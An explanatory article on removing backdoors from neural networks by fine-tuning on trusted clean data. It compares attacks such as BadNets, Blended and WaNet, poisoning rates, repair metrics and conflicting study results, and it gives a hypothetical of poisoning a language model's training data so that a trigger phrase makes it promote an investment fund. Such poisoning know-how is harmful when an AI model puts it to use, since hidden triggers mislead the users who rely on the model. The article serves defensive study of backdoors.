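# Removing backdoors from neural networks by fine-tuning on clean data

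## Backdoors, trusted data and how a repair is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned link between a trigger in the input and a response that an attacker chose. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern spread over a photograph or a phrase in a question. The network works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who trains on data from strangers, hires an outside service to do the training or downloads a trained model risks acquiring a backdoor.

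One proposed remedy is to train the network a little longer on a small set of examples that the owner trusts. This is meant to remove the link between trigger and response while preserving the network's normal ability, a result that researchers call purification. The procedure does not guarantee this, because the trusted examples never contain the trigger.

### How a poisoned training set creates a backdoor

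A network that classifies images calculates a probability for each class and labels the image with the most probable one. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, of which there can be millions. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label supplied with each example, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The program does not check whether the labels are correct.

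In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited that gap with a road-sign detector. Their data set held 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They made copies of stop-sign images, placed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the originals and copies together. The square is the only visible difference between the altered stop signs and ordinary ones, so the network can lower its loss on the altered copies only by using the square as a cue.

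The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

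The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a company trains a language model on 50,000 questions with good answers, collected from many contributors. One contributor sends in 200 questions about savings that contain the phrase "since the harbour froze", each with an answer that recommends the same investment fund. Similar questions without the phrase have sensible answers. The finished model could then give sensible advice to almost everybody but recommend the fund to anyone who types the phrase. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered, is 0.4%. Unlike the road-sign model, a language model has no fixed list of labels, so somebody has to decide which answers count as the attacker's.

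### Eight attacks

Researchers mostly test repairs against backdoors they plant themselves, using published attacks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 16 attacks and 27 defences, sorts the attacks by several properties. The two that matter most for what follows are whether the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, and whether the attacker only supplies data or also runs the training.

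Six of the attacks that recur in the literature on fine-tuning change the labels:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, typically a small white square in one corner.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a second picture or a random pattern faintly into the whole image; 115 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 97%.
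- SSBA, the sample-specific attack of Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a short text string in each image as invisible noise, and the noise differs from image to image.
- LF, the low-frequency attack of Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, adds a smooth pattern without the abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that give other triggers away.
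- Input-aware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to make a separate trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warps the whole image very slightly and adds nothing to it.

In the last two attacks, the attacker controls the training as well as the data, and so can teach the classifier what to ignore. WaNet also trains the classifier on correctly labeled images with other, random warps, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor.

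A person looking through the training set may notice changed labels, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Two further attacks avoid this by leaving every label correct. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduces SIG, which adds faint wave-like stripes to images that already belong to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the label-consistent attack, which makes such images harder to recognise and then adds a patch to them.

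The extra step is needed because a network can learn correctly labelled images without relying on the trigger. If a picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the network can get it right from the bird. When Turner and colleagues added the patch to unaltered images of the target class, the attack failed. Even with 25% of those images poisoned, its success rate passed 50% for only one class. So they distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, just enough to make the patch the easier cue. Barni and colleagues instead poisoned more images. In their experiments on handwritten digits, which used a gentle brightness ramp as the trigger, the attack weakened quickly once fewer than a fifth of the target class's images contained the ramp.

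Attacks with the same poisoning rate can differ in how they distribute poisoned images across classes, which complicates comparisons. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs divided equally into ten classes, so an attack that touches only one class can poison at most 10% of the training set. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) points out this limit for the label-consistent attack. At 10%, that attack puts the trigger on every training image of the target class, whereas a BadNets attack leaves most of that class's images clean.

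### What the defender has to work with

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a user who sends a training set and a network design to an outside company and gets trained weights back. The company may have added poisoned examples, altered the training procedure or set some weights by hand. The user keeps a set of clean examples that the company never saw, and can use them to test and repair the network.

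Later work keeps the same setup for the defender but usually provides less clean data. In the main experiments of *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the defender has the backdoored model and clean examples amounting to 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender can change any weight in the network but does not have the trigger or the poisoned examples, and in practice may not know whether a backdoor exists.

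Fine-tuning needs only the model's weights and the trusted examples, which is a large part of its appeal. Some defences need more. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, trains a new model on the entire poisoned training set and tries to identify the bad examples during training, so it is no use to someone who downloaded a finished model and never saw its training data.

### Fine-tuning and the two parts of a classifier

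Fine-tuning continues training from the weights that the model already has, normally on a much smaller data set. The program draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. A low rate tends to keep the weights near their starting point, while a higher rate can move them further but risks making the network worse at what it already does well. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs, or passes through the whole data set, at a learning rate of 0.01 and in batches of 256 images. With 2,500 trusted images, that comes to about ten steps per epoch and roughly a thousand in total. Somebody else had trained the network on twenty times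 as much data.

Which weights are updated also matters. Min and colleagues divide a classifier into a feature extractor, which is everything before the last layer, and a classifier head, which is the last linear layer. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. The head holds one list of weights per class. It multiplies the feature vector by each list entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for that class. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest score. Plain fine-tuning updates both parts with the ordinary loss, while linear probing freezes the extractor and trains only the head.

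A backdoor depends on both the feature extractor and the head. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer, near the end of the feature extractor, that became active only when the trigger was present. Later layers turned that activity into a wrong label. A repair could in principle stop the extractor from responding distinctively to the yellow square, or leave the extractor unchanged and stop the head from using that response to predict "speed limit".

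### Scoring a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's response. Turner and colleagues define it for a single target label as a conditional probability:

ASR = P( model's label for T(x) = target label | true label of x ≠ target label )

Here T(x) is the test image x with the trigger added. The condition excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally sized classes, because it would correctly assign the target-class images to the target class.

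Computing the ASR requires the trigger. Researchers have it because they planted the backdoor, but a defender with a suspect model does not and must find another check.

A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model now classifies triggered inputs correctly. If the stop sign with the yellow square changes from "speed limit" to "warning", the attack has failed but the car still does not stop. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label. Across the defences they tested on CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs, ASR and robust accuracy usually added up to nearly 100%, so most inputs that didn't get the target label got the correct one. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, the sum was usually well below 100%. Part of that shortfall is unrelated to backdoors, because one of their standard networks classifies only 57.81% of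 ordinary images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, the 200-class dataset, after normal training.

To compare defences by a single number, Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

The formula takes both falls as fractions. Because of the "max" terms, the rating does not reward a rise in accuracy or penalize a rise in ASR. For example, plain fine-tuning took a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor from 93.44% accuracy and 97.71% ASR to 92.48% and 82.22%. The ASR fell by 0.1549 and the accuracy by 0.0096, so the rating is (0.1549 − 0.0096 + 1) / 2, or about 57%.

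That may look like a half-successful repair. It isn't, since the trigger still works on more than four images in five. The reason lies in the "+ 1" and the division by two, which squeeze a difference that could run from −1 to 1 into a scale from 0 to 1. A defence that does nothing at all lands in the middle, at 50%. Four cases from Zhu and colleagues show how the scale behaves (all figures in per cent):

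| Attack and defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA, Neural Cleanse | 92.88 → 92.88 | 97.07 → 97.07 | 50.00 |
| Blended, plain fine-tuning | 93.44 → 92.48 | 97.71 → 82.22 | 57.26 |
| BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 55.99 → 52.24 | 27.81 → 2.09 | 60.99 |
| SIG, anti-backdoor learning | 84.49 → 48.06 | 97.87 → 0.00 | 80.72 |

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. Against SSBA, it left the model unchanged and scored 50.00.

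The rating in the last row is the most misleading. It is still above 80%, even though the model now gets more than half of ordinary images wrong after the backdoor is removed. DER gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, and few people who want to use a model would accept that tradeoff.

In the BadNets row, by contrast, the rating understates the repair. The attacker wanted the model to mistake each class for the next one, and the backdoor worked on only 27.81% of triggered images before the repair. The repair removed nearly all of the backdoor, yet the rating is less than four points above that of the Blended model, whose backdoor survived almost intact. Because the BadNets model had so little ASR to remove, even a perfect repair with no loss of accuracy would have scored only about 64%.

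## Running plain fine-tuning, and where it succeeds

Anyone who can train a network can run plain fine-tuning on it. The published experiments use different settings but follow much the same routine:

1. Load the suspect model's weights. Keep the classifier head if the task stays the same. For a new task, replace it with an untrained head that has one output per new class.
2. Leave every layer free to change or, for linear probing, only the head.
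3. Choose a learning rate. Liu and colleagues went below the rate of the original training, because they expected the final weights to lie close to the starting ones. Zhu and colleagues kept the original rate of 0.01. Min and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and much higher rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for linear probing.
4. Run through the trusted data again and again with the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs is typical.
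5. Stop after the planned number of epochs, or once the loss has stopped falling.

Fine-tuning is fast. The networks that Liu and colleagues repaired converged within minutes on high-end graphics processors. Even on AlexNet, a large image network for its time, fine-tuning finished within an hour, while training from scratch can take more than six days.

Deciding when to stop fine-tuning is harder, because the defender wants the ASR to reach zero but cannot measure it without the trigger. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute, since the model with the higher clean accuracy can be the one whose backdoor still works. After fine-tuning, one of the CIFAR-10 models in Zhu and colleagues had 90.29% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.70%, while another had 92.47% clean accuracy and an ASR of 90.04%.

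### Faces, spoken digits and road signs

Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning in 2018 on three kinds of network. The trigger was a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken digits and a Post-it note for road signs. They also built a second version of each backdoor for an attacker who expects a defence that deletes inactive neurons. This attacker packs the backdoor into the neurons that ordinary inputs use, and leaves the inactive ones in place as decoys. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning:

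| Network | Ordinary attack | Attack with decoy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Road signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one network, roughly halved the attack's success rate in another and barely reduced it in the third, the road-sign network. Accuracy on clean data stayed the same or rose in all three. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alone does not strongly protect against a sophisticated attacker, and the road-sign result shows that an unsophisticated attacker can also defeat it.

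The road-sign figures need careful interpretation. The attack aims to have a sign with the note classified as a randomly chosen wrong class, so any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker. The case also shows that heavy poisoning is not enough to make a backdoor easy to remove, since the attacker added a triggered copy of every training image.

The paper also advises attackers to keep using the ordinary attack if they expect fine-tuning. Its results support this for road signs, where the ordinary attack still succeeds 92.1% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 41.9% for the alternative, but its results for spoken digits contradict it.

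### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues held the dataset, network and repair fixed and changed the attack. They used CIFAR-10, a PreAct-ResNet18 network, a 10% poisoning rate and trusted data equal to 5% of the training set. Besides the eight attacks described earlier, they tested a BadNets variant that shifts every class to the next one, and Trojan, whose patch the attacker computes from a network's own neurons. Plain fine-tuning gave these results (all figures in per cent):

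| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, every class shifted | 74.42 → 1.16 | 91.89 → 91.07 |
| WaNet | 98.90 → 1.26 | 92.80 → 93.14 |
| BadNets, one target class | 93.79 → 1.70 | 91.82 → 90.29 |
| SIG | 97.87 → 5.74 | 84.49 → 90.47 |
| Label-consistent | 99.93 → 10.76 | 84.55 → 90.38 |
| Trojan | 99.99 → 35.50 | 93.47 → 92.59 |
| Input-aware | 98.35 → 65.85 | 94.03 → 93.00 |
| Blended | 97.71 → 82.22 | 93.44 → 92.48 |
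| SSBA | 97.07 → 90.04 | 92.88 → 92.47 |
| LF | 99.06 → 93.89 | 93.01 → 92.37 |
| **Average** | **95.71 → 38.81** | **91.24 → 91.83** |

The average is a bad guide to any particular model, since only Trojan ended up near it. Five backdoors dropped to a success rate of 11% or less, while three still worked on more than 80% of images.

Fine-tuning removed SIG's faint stripes and WaNet's warp, both of which cover the whole image, but it failed against the faint whole-image patterns of Blended, SSBA and LF. Its failures therefore can't be explained just by a trigger being faint and spread over the whole image.

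The results for SIG and the label-consistent attack need a caveat, because at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 both attacks put the trigger on every training image of the target class. The resulting models start at about 84.5% clean accuracy, eight or nine points below most of the others. That is roughly what a ten-class model would lose if it could hardly recognise one class without the trigger. The trusted data contain about 250 clean images of that class, so fine-tuning can teach the model a lot about recognising it without the trigger.

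At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the class's images stay clean and both models start with accuracy above 93%. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning then left the ASR at 92.41% for SIG and 96.29% for the label-consistent attack. In their experiments, fine-tuning removed these backdoors only when the poisoning had already visibly lowered the model's accuracy.

A rise in clean accuracy does not show that a repair has worked, either. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, traced some of these rises to a configuration file in BackdoorBench. The file schedules the first learning-rate cut for the WaNet and Input-aware models after training ends, so the rate never falls and the models are less accurate than they could be. Xu and colleagues also trained near-identical models with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. Fine-tuning and two related defences still raised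 the accuracy of the WaNet versions by 1.84 points on average. Since these models had no working backdoor to remove, the gain came from the extra training.

### The same attack on other networks and datasets

BadNets is supposed to be the easy case. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more datasets and a second network, VGG19-BN, again with 10% poisoning and 5% trusted data. The ASR that remained after fine-tuning a one-target BadNets model varied enormously:

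| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.70% | 2.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.44% | 99.45% |
| German road signs | 45.77% | 30.37% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the same fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in one network but had no effect on it in the other. On road signs, it failed in both. The PreAct-ResNet18 models for road signs still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 62.43% across eight attacks, far higher than the CIFAR-10 average.

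Much of the evidence comes from small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of them on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder and more realistic benchmark. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the setup, so success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how a defence will perform on a different model.

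### Fewer poisoned examples make a tougher backdoor

Min and colleagues found that lightly poisoned models were harder to clean than heavily poisoned ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, then repaired them with trusted data equal to 2% of the training set. They looked for settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%.

At 10% and above, both plain fine-tuning and linear probing worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA. For the label-consistent attack, 5% was enough. Linear probing, which retrains only one layer, did better here than full fine-tuning. It brought every attack success rate below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

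At lower rates both methods collapsed. These are the ASRs with 1% of the training set poisoned:

| Attack | No repair | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% |
| Label-consistent | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% |

Averaged over these four attacks at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, the ASR was 89.94% without repair, 74.36% after plain fine-tuning and 90.91% after linear probing. Linear probing was, if anything, slightly worse than no repair. SSBA lowers the fine-tuning average considerably, and it was already a weak backdoor before the repair, when it worked on only 50.20% of triggered images at 0.5% poisoning.

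Min and colleagues saw the same pattern with two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on the German road signs. Zhu and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning worked less well at a lower poisoning rate. When they cut the rate from 10% to 5%, the average ASR after fine-tuning rose from 38.81% to 64.24%.

Min and colleagues propose that a heavily poisoned network separates triggered images from real members of the target class, while a lightly poisoned one mixes them together. Whatever the reason, an attacker who poisons 500 images instead of 5,000 is less likely to be noticed and also gets a backdoor that is harder to remove.

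### Two studies that disagree

On some attacks the two studies contradict each other. At a 10% poisoning rate, Min and colleagues count Blended and SSBA among the backdoors that plain fine-tuning removes. Zhu and colleagues still had 82.22% and 90.04% ASR on the same dataset at the same rate. The two groups also disagree about the label-consistent attack at 5%. Their setups differed in several ways:

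| | Zhu and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct-ResNet18 | ResNet-18 |
| Learning rate of the original training | 0.01 | 0.1 at the start |
| Trusted images | 2,500 (5%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Source of the trusted images | The training set, already learned | Set aside before training |
| Learning rate of the repair | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Share of the added picture in a Blended image | 0.1 | 0.2 |

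The amount of trusted data can't explain the difference, because the group with less of it had more success. Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 5,000 trusted images, and the Blended backdoor still worked 77.20% of the time.

The stronger Blended pattern is a better candidate explanation. A picture mixed in at twice the strength may be easier for the feature extractor to keep separate, and Min and colleagues found repairs easy under that condition. But this doesn't explain the SSBA results, because both groups took that trigger from BackdoorBench.

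The learning rate and the origin of the trusted images remain plausible explanations for both attacks. For the same gradient, a learning rate of 0.03 moves the weights three times as far per step as 0.01. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their own repairs failed because the model already fitted the trusted examples well, so the loss did little to change it. Images the model has never seen should produce larger errors and therefore larger changes.

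Neither explanation accounts for BadNets, where the disagreement is reversed. With 5% poisoning, Zhu and colleagues cut the ASR of the one-target version to 2.50%, while Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning failed. If Min and colleagues' setup simply made repairs easier, fine-tuning should have worked there too.

A re-test from October 2026 reproduces both of the conflicting BadNets results. Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's code with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, and fine-tuning brought the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 models. In their separate ResNet-18 setup, with 5% poisoning and trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, only one of eight models reached that level, and the average ASR after fine-tuning was 37%. The poisoning rate, the network and the code all changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Reproducing both results does make it less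 likely that either earlier group made a mistake. The network design and the original training are the obvious things to vary next, one at a time.

### What the owner does with the model afterwards

All of these experiments repair a model for the task it already performs. Many people who download a model want to adapt it to a different task, so they would fine-tune it anyway. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) compared three such settings in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*.

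The easiest model to clean was a pretrained encoder, a feature extractor that someone else has trained on unlabeled images. The user adds a classifier and trains it for a particular task. The attack, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to give triggered images almost the same vector as a target image chosen by the attacker. The ASR was 99.8% when the user froze an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained only a classifier for STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. Training the whole model instead reduced the ASR to 12.7% within one epoch. That is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, if the count includes images that already belong to the target class.

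The frozen case contrasts with the linear probing results at high poisoning rates. A classifier can treat triggered images differently only if the encoder gives them different vectors, and BadEncoder is designed to prevent that. The quick success of full fine-tuning deserves some caution because it rests on one attack, and attacks on encoders normally assume that the user will leave the encoder frozen. An attacker who expected the user to train everything might do better.

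In the transfer setting, the user takes a trained classifier, replaces its head and trains the whole model for a new task. Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them for CIFAR-10 or German road signs. Most of the backdoors became much weaker. With BadNets and CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch, then stayed around 20% and was 22.1% after 100 epochs.

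The original target class no longer exists in this setting, so the attacker can at best get all triggered images classified into a single class of the new task. With ten classes, even a clean model would put about a tenth of them in any given class, so the remaining 22.1% overstates the backdoor's strength, though some of the backdoor probably survives.

Zhu and colleagues studied the hardest setting, where the owner uses the model as it is, as did Min and colleagues. Even after Sha and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs on a clean version of the entire training set, the Blended backdoor, planted at a 10% poisoning rate, had an ASR of 97.8%.

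That is a third result for Blended at 10%, and it fits both of the remaining explanations for the disagreement. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned at the original training's learning rate, which they report as 0.001, a tenth of the rate Zhu and colleagues used, and the model had already trained on nearly all of these images. The result also rules out a shortage of clean data as the general reason for failure. The claim in their title holds for plain fine-tuning only on the encoder. For a model used as it is, they had to switch to a schedule with much higher learning rates.

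### Image-text and speech models

CLIP-style models have an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They have no fixed classifier head, so they label a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each class and picking the closest. The clean accuracy below measures how often they choose the right class this way.

*CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes a backdoored image-text model on 100,000 trusted image-caption pairs, 3.3% of the original training data. Plain fine-tuning uses only the loss that pulls matching images and captions together. *CleanCLIP* adds a second loss that compares each image and each text with an altered copy of itself. This is meant to train each encoder independently of the other and so weaken the false link between a trigger and a caption.

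With both losses, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 0.1% and 11.08% across four attacks, with clean accuracy at 18% to 19%. The added loss alone brought the ASR below 1%, but clean accuracy was only 11% to 13%. Most of the drop in ASR therefore seems to come from the added loss. Including the ordinary loss preserves more of the model's accuracy, but it also raised the ASR by about ten percentage points in three of the four cases.

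A later paper, *Perturb and Recover* (2024), argues that this defence is biased towards certain kinds of trigger and is not effective against structured ones. Its tests include a BadNets variant with a striped pattern. A low ASR against four standard triggers is therefore weak evidence that the defence works against triggers of a different design.

Speech models show a similar split. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that a particular person's voice sets off. Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed it from Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser. One clean dataset reduced the attack success rate to at most 2.3%, and another reduced it to 0.0% whether or not it included that person's voice. But in a speech system built on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning on the first dataset only reduced the average attack success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%.

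### Conditions for success

Plain fine-tuning gets a clear yes in two rows of this table, each based on a single attack. The row for pretrained encoders uses BadEncoder, and the row for CIFAR-10 models at a 10% poisoning rate uses BadNets. Where the table gives no dataset, the model is a CIFAR-10 image classifier that its owner uses as is.

| Condition | Does plain fine-tuning work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
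| Pretrained encoder, all layers trained for a new task | Yes, within one epoch | Sha and colleagues, BadEncoder only |
| Finished classifier, new head and new task | Mostly, with some residue | Sha and colleagues |
| BadNets, 10% poisoned | Yes | Zhu and colleagues, Min and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
| BadNets, 10% poisoned, other datasets | Anything from 0.44% to 99.45% ASR left | Zhu and colleagues |
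| BadNets, 5% poisoned | Disputed | Yes in Zhu and colleagues; no in Min and colleagues; one model in eight in Xu and colleagues |
| Blended, 10% poisoned | Disputed | Yes in Min and colleagues; no in Zhu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues |
| SSBA, 10% poisoned | Disputed | Yes in Min and colleagues; no in Zhu and colleagues |
| LF, 10% poisoned | No | Zhu and colleagues |
| Correct labels, every image of the target class poisoned | Largely | Zhu and colleagues |
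| 1% poisoned or less | No, unless the backdoor was weak already | Min and colleagues, four attacks |
| Speech model with a voice as trigger | Depends on the model | *You Are the Trigger* |

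## Why clean data can leave the trigger link intact

### A weight that clean data never reaches

A model with one extra weight is enough to show the problem. Let the score for the attacker's target label be

score = w·x + v·t

Here x is the list of ordinary features in an image and w is the list of their weights. t is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoor is the single weight v. If v is large, adding the trigger pushes any image towards the target label.

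The gradient on v equals the gradient on the score multiplied by t. Every trusted image has t = 0, so the gradient on v is exactly zero. This holds for any loss computed from the scores and any number of images, so on this model, having more clean images does not help the defender.

One thing does act on v. Training programs usually include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and a decay λ,

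v after n steps = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × v at the start

A common value of λ is 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.01, v keeps about 99.5% of its size after 1,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, it keeps about 95%. Halving v at the 0.01 rate would take roughly 139,000 steps, or about 14,000 passes through 2,500 images in batches of 256.

The ASR could in principle fall even if v stayed the same, because the trigger works only when v exceeds the true label's lead over the target label. If v is 8 and the lead is 5, for example, the trigger would stop working if clean training widened the lead to 9. But training with the usual loss widens the lead very little once the model is confident. In a two-class model, a lead of 5 already gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient on the scores is proportional to the remaining 0.7%.

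Plain fine-tuning reliably removes BadNets from CIFAR-10 models at a 10% poisoning rate, although this toy model, taken literally, implies that it should almost never work. Deep networks differ from the toy model because they have no weight reserved for the trigger. A filter that responds to a yellow square also responds to other yellow things, and later layers pass both signals through the same weights. Clean training therefore changes the weights that carry the backdoor. The open question is whether those changes weaken the backdoor, strengthen it or have little effect on it.

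### Two neurons and a push that runs out

The next simplest case has two neurons, and here clean data can push against the backdoor. A classifier labels an image positive or negative by the sign of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the activities of the two neurons:

| | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| z₁, the strong feature | 0.1 to 1 | −1 to −0.1 |
| z₂, the weak feature | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |

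All values within a range are equally likely, and the two neurons vary independently for a given label. The trigger sets one neuron to a fixed positive value k, and the attacker wants positive images labelled negative.

The attacker has to use the weak neuron, because clean images require a positive w₁, so a large z₁ only makes an image look more positive. A negative w₂ and a large k make the attack work. With w₁ = 20, w₂ = −10 and k = 3, a triggered positive image scores at most 20 − 30 = −10, so the attack always succeeds. The least clear-cut clean positive image scores 20 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the model also classifies every clean image correctly.

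Without weight decay, fine-tuning this model on clean images with the hinge loss leaves its weights unchanged. The hinge loss is zero for any image that the model classifies correctly by a margin of at least 1. Every clean image meets that condition, so the loss and the gradient are both zero.

With smaller weights, fine-tuning does change the weights somewhat. If w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2.5, about 14% of clean images fall short of the margin. Their gradients always raise w₂, because z₂ has the same sign as the label, and raising w₂ far enough would remove the backdoor. But z₂ never exceeds 0.1 in size, so each step raises w₂ only slightly. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 raise it by at most about 0.07, and the trigger still works on every positive image.

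If both weights started at zero, training on the same clean data would make w₂ positive, and this backdoor could not form. So data good enough to train a clean model from scratch may still not repair a backdoored one.

This model assumes fixed features, so it describes linear probing better than full fine-tuning. It also assumes that the trigger drives a neuron far outside its normal range and that clean images barely use that neuron. Real backdoors need not have either property.

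### Small gradients on familiar images

Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar stall in a real network. They took the CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor whose ASR was still 82.22% after fine-tuning, and examined the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. On the first batch of trusted images, the gradients on all the neurons were very small. By the end of fine-tuning, most neurons' weight norms had changed only slightly. (The norm is the overall size of a neuron's list of weights.)

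They also ranked the neurons by how much the trigger changed their activity. The neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had gradients of about the same size as the others, so fine-tuning did not change them more than the others. This finding led to their sharpness-aware method, designed to change those neurons more.

These measurements fit their suspicion that the model had already learned the trusted images, and they match the two-neuron case, where the gradient vanishes once every margin is large enough. But the direct evidence covers only one attack and one layer, and the gradients come from a single batch. Norms also don't measure changes of direction, so a neuron's weights can change a good deal while their overall size stays the same.

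The BadNets and WaNet models in the same study pose a bigger difficulty, because fine-tuning worked on both even though their trusted images were just as familiar.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned on images that none of their models had seen, and this still failed to remove the backdoor from most of the lightly poisoned models. Using images a model has already seen may slow the repair, but something about the backdoor itself must matter too.

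### Triggered images among the target class

The idea that light poisoning mixes triggered images with the target class comes from feature plots. Min and colleagues plotted half of the CIFAR-10 test set for two models with Blended backdoors that targeted the aeroplane class. The triggered images formed a separate group at 10% poisoning but lay among the real aeroplanes at 1%.

This would explain why linear probing fails at low poisoning rates. Suppose the feature extractor turns a triggered picture of a truck into nearly the same vector as a picture of an aeroplane. A linear head must then give the two pictures nearly the same scores. It can't classify the truck correctly without misclassifying the aeroplane, however long the defender retrains it.

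The plots are weak evidence. They use t-SNE, a method designed to map long vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. It doesn't preserve distances reliably, and points that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the hundreds of dimensions that the head uses. The plots also cover only one attack.

Zhu and colleagues made a t-SNE plot of their own Blended model, at 10% poisoning, and found that the triggered images still clustered together after fine-tuning. They took this clustering to explain the high ASR. Min and colleagues consider a separate cluster the reason a backdoor is easy to remove, so a cluster alone can't explain both outcomes.

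Min and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. They replaced the head with a random one, froze it and trained only the feature extractor. With 1% and 0.5% of the data poisoned, this lowered the average ASR to 15.11%, compared with 90.91% after linear probing. Changing the features clearly helps, and they based their repair method, feature shift tuning, on that result. It is less clear that tangled features had been protecting the backdoor, because the intervention also discards the compromised head and may move the extractor's weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning does. Either change could explain the improvement.

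A simpler experiment would separate these possibilities by freezing the backdoored extractor and training a new, randomly initialised head on clean images. If the old head contains a link from a distinct trigger feature, as in the toy models, the new head should lack that link and the ASR should collapse. If triggered images lie among the aeroplanes, the new head should classify them as aeroplanes too. The BadEncoder attack produces the second result, but it is designed to make the vectors match.

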